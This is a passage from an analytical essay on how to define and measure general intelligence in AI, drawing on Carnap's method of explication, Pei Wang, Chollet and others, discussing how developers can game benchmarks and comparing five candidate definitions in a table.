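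However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had helped to solve long-standing open problems by the time it was released. Memorised FrontierMath answers would not have helped with those problems, so these solutions are much better evidence of mathematical ability than the score. They also make it more likely that the score was largely genuine.

The AI proofs of 2026 rule out memorisation more thoroughly than any freshly written test could. No proof of the Riemann hypothesis had existed before, so none could have leaked into the training data. The systems may have only recombined known techniques, but most human proofs do that too, and mathematicians had been free to try the same combinations since 1859.

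Mathematics may be unusual in how closely the measure matches the goal. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the ones before. Unless the checker has a bug or someone misstated the theorem, the only way to get a high score is to prove the theorem. Software tests leave more room for a high score without the capability, since a patch can pass them and still be wrong, and a research write-up leaves even more. In these experiments, the gap between score and capability roughly increases with how much the automatic check leaves out.

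The proofs don't show how reliable the systems are. Companies announce the problems their models solve but rarely say how many they tried, so a model that produced a celebrated proof may still have a low success rate on open problems. The Navier–Stokes proof is also weak evidence that Astra's test score carried over to discovery, because the proof came from an unreleased OpenAI model. Epoch AI now has a version of FrontierMath made up of open problems, which could give a clearer answer if Epoch AI records failures as carefully as successes.

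Success in mathematics has also not carried over evenly to work that depends on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 results show continued exponential progress on some capabilities and weaker performance on tasks that can't be checked automatically. The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Someone designing an evaluation has to decide what is worth measuring, whereas mathematicians already agree on what would count as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

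## What a good definition of general intelligence would need

AI researchers don't agree on what counts as intelligence the way mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, and some think they can manage without a definition for now.

### Whether anyone needs a definition yet

MIRI argued in 2013 against waiting for a precise definition of AGI before discussing it. Sciences usually get their precise definitions late. People counted for thousands of years before mathematicians properly defined "number" in the twentieth century. Engineers also developed self-driving cars without settling what the phrase meant, and the vagueness doesn't seem to have held them back much. The phrase might have covered a car that followed a buried cable, one that drove itself for 98.2 per cent of a trip across the United States in 1995, or Google's car, which had covered more than 500,000 miles but still struggled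 on snowy roads.

The example supports less than it seems to, because engineers could disagree about how good a car had to be to count as self-driving and still agree on what made one car better than another. As MIRI notes, they measured progress by measures such as accident rates and the share of the time a car could run without help. People who disagree about intelligence often can't agree which of two programs has more of it.

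In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that AI can be dangerous even if we can't define intelligence, just as a forest fire burns people whether or not they understand the chemistry. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to postpone thinking about AI risk until philosophers have agreed on a definition. It is less helpful to someone deciding what to build or whether a particular machine is dangerous, because that person needs to know what to look for.

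Pei Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), argues that AI researchers can't avoid having a definition of intelligence. Anyone who tries to build AI has chosen a goal and a way of judging success, and that choice is a working definition, even if they think defining intelligence is a waste of time. Wang finds five such goals in the field: to copy the structure of the brain, to behave like a person, to solve hard problems, to reproduce separate mental functions such as planning and perception, or to follow a general principle of rational choice. These goals lead to different research. For example, a team that wants to copy the brain has to care about details of neurons that a team solving practical problems can ignore.

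Wang also holds that progress towards one of these goals need not bring progress towards the others. Deep Blue is a good example of this, but language models are not, since training them to predict what people write also made them good at solving problems. That was a discovery, though, and a project can't rely on making a similar one.

More evidence doesn't settle which definition to use either, because the same systems can count as AGI under one definition and not under another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* checks whether five families of definition support the claim that the generative systems of 2024 and 2025 were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supports it. The claim fails under DeepMind's levels, the list of human abilities and skill-acquisition efficiency, and it can't be judged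 under the economic definition without evidence of how many workers the systems could replace. One person chose and scored the definitions, so someone else might score them differently.

### Carnap's method of explication

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced a similar muddle over the word "probability". In a book of 1950 he described a method he called explication, in which someone replaces a vague everyday concept with a more exact and more useful one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* sets out his four requirements for the new concept, all of which are matters of degree:

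- Similarity: people can use it in most of the cases where they used the old one, although "considerable differences are permitted".
- Exactness: clear rules say when it applies.
- Fruitfulness: it helps researchers to state general laws and connect them with what they already know.
- Simplicity: it is as simple as the other three requirements allow.

Carnap's example was "fish", which in everyday use once included whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept because they could make more generalisations that were true of the whole group. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives a more recent example, astronomers' 2006 definition of a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, is massive enough for gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto was the only one of the nine familiar planets that did not qualify.

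Fruitfulness is the requirement that AI tests most often fail. Chen quotes Carnap on psychologists who defined a quantity by describing a test exactly, then gave it up when they found no laws connecting it with other quantities. A person's IQ score is fruitful because it predicts how they will do at school and at work. Sanghi and Dowe's program got a near-average score on the same scale, but its score predicted only how it would do on similar tests.

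The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that explication only manages "to change the subject" and leaves the original question unanswered. Carnap replied that many such questions only seemed deep because ordinary words are vague, and that they disappear once someone states them precisely. Strawson's objection applies to AI. A parent who asks whether a tutoring program is intelligent probably wants to know if it will cope when a child asks something unexpected, and they can't learn that from a score on grid puzzles. But the parent's question can be made more precise without losing its point, which is roughly what Carnap wanted.

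Carnap also concluded that "probability" referred to two different concepts: how strongly the evidence supports a claim, and how often something happens in the long run. People who seemed to offer rival definitions were often defining different things.

"Intelligence" may also refer to two different things. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, separates a system's skill at a given time, S(t), from the rate at which experience increases that skill, S′(t), and would reserve the word "intelligence" for the rate. Suppose two AI assistants both score 80 on a bookkeeping test after a week of practice, but the first started at 75 and the second at 20. An employer who needs only bookkeeping has no reason to prefer either, but one whose needs change every month would probably want the second.

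People seldom need this distinction when they compare each other. Wang argues that this is because humans start life with fairly similar abilities, so the most skilled person has usually learned fastest. The original IQ formula relied on this similarity. It divided a child's mental age by their actual age and multiplied the result by 100, so a six-year-old who performed like a typical eight-year-old had an IQ of 133. Computer programs start with very different abilities, and a program with a high score may have learned nothing.

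### What researchers have asked of a definition

Wang applies Carnap's requirements to AI. A definition of intelligence has to include ordinary people, but it can't be so specific to humans that nothing else could qualify, or so broad that a sorting program would. It can't rely on words such as "mind" and "thinking", which are just as hard to define. To be fruitful, it should help designers decide which features of the human mind to reproduce and which to leave out.

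Wang defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". The system has limited processing power, and new tasks can arrive at any moment, be about anything and need an answer in time. A delivery driver who finds a road closed in an unfamiliar city is in this position. The driver doesn't know all the streets and has no time to compare every route, but can choose a reasonable one and remember how it went. A program that checks every possible route without time pressure doesn't show intelligence in this sense, even if it finds a better one.

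Chen reports that 56 per cent of the experts in one survey agreed with Wang's definition, a higher share than for any of the other eight definitions. Chen considers it too broad, because viruses and tardigrades also adapt to their surroundings. This objection mostly fails, because Wang counts only changes that occur within one system's lifetime and depend on its experience, which excludes evolution. A harder problem is that Wang counts attempts to adapt even when they don't work. This is fair to a system that learns sensible lessons from a world that then changes, but it gives an examiner very little to measure.

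The philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo, in *Intelligent Behaviour*, proposes five requirements. A concept of intelligence should not favour any species, any origin (evolved or designed) or any internal mechanism. It should explain something that "cognition" and "rationality" don't already explain, and it should refine scientists' use of the word rather than replace it. He suggests calling a system intelligent if its behaviour is "often enough" general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive. He leaves "often enough" vague on purpose because he doubts that strict definitions exist for most interesting scientific concepts.

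Computer engineers Sritriratanarak and Garcia want the opposite. In *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence* (2023), they call the question "is ChatGPT intelligent?" nonsensical until someone supplies a strict definition, which they think should be mathematical and refer only to a system's inputs and outputs. They break intelligence down into learning, knowledge and reasoning. Learning, for example, means that new information improves related reasoning without making other reasoning worse. An examiner can check this from outside, so their approach can deal with Block's machine and its stored replies, at least if the examiner teaches it something new. However, an examiner who sees only inputs and outputs can't tell how much a system knew before the test began.

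Chen uses Carnap's requirements to judge six existing definitions, and adds two checks on fruitfulness. Researchers should be able to test the definition with reasonable resources, and whoever does better on the test should usually do better in similar situations outside it. Both checks are sensible, but not all of Chen's verdicts on the definitions are reliable. Chen marks down skill-acquisition efficiency for assuming unlimited data, although Chollet's formula divides by the experience a system has used.

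Chen's preferred definition of intelligence is "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that ...". Chen's objection to defining intelligence simply as problem-solving ability also applies to the second half of this definition. Chen argues that a person inside a fast and immensely strong robot can solve more problems than they could alone, but is no more intelligent. The robot would also let that person benefit more from the same predictions.

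All these writers want a definition that could apply to something very unlike a human, and most of them make learning or adaptation central. Morris and colleagues likewise count learning new skills among the tasks of a general system. Their principles for *Levels of AGI* drew on nine earlier definitions and case studies, according to *Defining AI Agents*.

The requirements start to conflict over how general a general intelligence has to be. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that a definition of general intelligence must describe something that is both truly general and feasible. It rejects human-level intelligence as too specialised, and the ability to do anything computable as impossible. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) also objects to "human-level", but because the phrase doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or what resources. A researcher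 can fix that by specifying all three, as DeepMind's newer framework begins to do. This makes the definition more exact but also more human-centred, which is a drawback by Coelho Mollo's standards.

### Exactness and gaming

Carnap was writing for scientists whose subjects mostly don't react to definitions. Whales, for example, stayed the same when zoologists changed the meaning of "fish". But AI developers may change what they build in response to a definition of intelligence, and an exact definition gives them a precise target.

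*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) discusses this conflict for measures in general. A teacher who notices that good students ask more questions might start giving marks for questions. Students would then ask many more, including some that waste the class's time. A simple, open measure is easy to understand and looks fair, but its simplicity and openness can also make it easy to exploit. As defences, Manheim suggests keeping the measure secret, choosing it at random, using several measures at once, or deciding on it only after people have done the work.

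Random choice is especially useful because it makes the tasks in a test unpredictable while the rules stay exact and public. If an examiner announces a test made up of 20 kinds of task, a developer can get full marks with 20 tricks, one for each kind. If the examiner instead publishes a list of 1,000 kinds and draws 20 after the developer has handed over the system, the same 20 tricks will cover, on average, less than half of one task. To cover half the draw, the developer would need about 500 tricks, and building the general capability may be less work.

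*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) suggests also using such a lottery to set test conditions. It warns that if the standard for AGI were 85 per cent on an equally weighted list of human abilities, companies would train on similar questions and add tools until they reached it. Examiners could instead choose at random whether to add a delay, take away some of the system's tools or change the kind of material. The paper accepts that determined companies would still find ways to game this.

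Drawing test tasks at random makes scores depend partly on luck. A system that can do 600 of the 1,000 kinds of task should score 60 per cent, but on a random draw of 20 tasks its score will typically be off by about 11 points. Two equally good systems tested on separate draws would differ by 15 points or more about 40 per cent of the time. With 400 tasks, the typical error falls to about 2 points, but someone has to write and mark all 400.

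If the examiner chooses the measure after the system is built, a hostile examiner could pick whatever the system turned out to be bad at. The examiner could prevent this by leaving a sealed list of tasks with a third party before seeing the system. The developer still couldn't prepare for the tasks, and the examiner couldn't change them.

### Requirements for a definition that people will optimise

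Carnap's four requirements still apply to a definition that developers will try to satisfy, but they are not enough. The failures of earlier definitions suggest six more.

A definition should state the capability separately from any test of it, so that people can reject a flawed test and keep the goal, as OpenAI did when it gave up on SWE-bench Verified.

A good definition should also specify what effects the capability ought to have on tasks outside the test, because calling a capability a "core" is a claim about what it causes. Someone who concludes from a model's success at unfamiliar games that it has become better at learning in general should be willing to predict that it will also master an unfamiliar accounting package from fewer examples than the previous model needed. Without such predictions, models could meet the definition for years without anyone noticing that it had picked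 out a correlate of intelligence instead of the core.

Evidence of intelligence should come from several measures. Wang holds that any one test adds to the evidence about a system's intelligence but can't settle it. The measures also have to differ more than the twelve IQ tests that Sanghi and Dowe used, so that one trick won't work on all of them.

The tasks need to be of a new type. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) explains that a fixed benchmark samples one range of situations, so a high score can't show how a system will do when the situations change. New questions of the old type are not enough, because a shortcut may work on them too.

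An examiner should report a score together with what the system started with and what resources it used. In the bookkeeping example, both assistants finish with a score of 80, but the first gained 5 points and the second gained 60. These gains aren't quite comparable, since the first assistant had less room to improve, so an examiner should look for tasks on which both start low. Resources matter for a similar reason. Wang points out that people don't usually consider it intelligent to try every possibility and pick the best, and Sritriratanarak and Garcia require a system to plan "in a timely manner" because brute force could otherwise succeed.

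Finally, whoever proposes a definition should say in advance which results would count against a system. Otherwise, companies and critics could change the standard afterwards, as Coelho Mollo's phrase "often enough" would allow.

### Five candidates compared

The table shows how well five definitions meet these requirements when each is considered together with the main tests researchers have built for it. A rating of "Partly" covers a wide range of how well a definition meets a requirement.

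| Definition | Separate from its test | Predicts untested tasks | Unlike measures | Fresh tasks | Prior knowledge and resources | Failure stated in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| List of human abilities | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Universal intelligence | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
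| Economic work | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |

The Turing test does worst, though this is a little unfair because Turing never offered it as a definition. Its best feature is that interrogators can invent their own questions, but few make good use of this. The pass mark is clear, but failing is weak evidence that a system lacks intelligence. Wang notes that we couldn't expect an intelligent alien to pass.

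Hendrycks and colleagues' definition lists ten quite different human abilities and describes each one separately from its benchmarks, but it draws on a theory of people that may not predict much about machines. It discourages workarounds such as internet searches, but awards points for general knowledge regardless of how much training it took. A system needs full marks to count as AGI, but testers have too much freedom in marking for this to be a strict standard. Wang also worries that definitions built from separate functions encourage researchers to work on each function alone, leaving nobody responsible for making them work together.

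Universal intelligence is the most exact of the five. It covers every environment a computer could generate, which gives examiners an endless supply of varied, fresh tasks. It predicts average success across those environments but almost nothing about any particular complex task. It takes no account of computing resources or built-in answers, and it has no threshold below which a system fails. Wang admires its exactness and simplicity but thinks they reduce its similarity and fruitfulness.

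Skill-acquisition efficiency best meets the six requirements. It makes a clear prediction, at least within a chosen range of tasks, that a system that learns some of them efficiently should learn the others with little practice. The ARC tests use hidden tasks, but all three present them as coloured grids, and Wang found the original puzzles too dependent on vision. Chollet's formula leaves out how much computing a system uses, and the tests can't measure prior knowledge. ARC Prize has admitted that one of its predictions failed, which is good practice, but it hasn't said what result would show that a system lacks general intelligence. The verdict is also somewhat weaker because several of the requirements resemble criticisms that Chollet had already made of other tests.

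Definitions based on economic work cover the widest range of tasks, since the economy contains thousands of different jobs. OpenAI's charter specifies a result but not the capability needed to achieve it, so we could predict little about how a system that met this definition would perform in a new job. Real work keeps producing new problems, but GDPval and the Remote Labor Index use fixed sets of tasks. Employers care what a system costs to run, which accounts for some of the resources it uses but none of those used to train it. Nobody has settled which jobs count, so there is no agreed point at which a company would have to admit that its system falls short. More basically, Wang asks why the problems in employment tests should require intelligence when other problems don't.

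No candidate fully accounts for prior knowledge and resources, and none has a clear criterion for failure. Such a criterion would be fairly easy to add. For example, someone could define general intelligence as the ability to reach a competent worker's standard in fields for which nobody has prepared the system, given the teaching, time and money that a new worker would get. Outsiders would choose ten fields and seal the list before the developers handed over their system. The developers would agree beforehand that the system didn't qualify if it failed in more than three.

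The gap over prior knowledge is harder to close, because it isn't clear what "nobody has prepared the system" means for a model trained on much of the internet. Human trainees also bring knowledge from school. Examiners could search the training data for close copies of the tasks, if companies let them. They could also write new software or invent a new set of accounting rules after training had ended. The training data couldn't include these, but it might include thousands of similar examples, and nobody yet has a reliable way to work out how much that should count.
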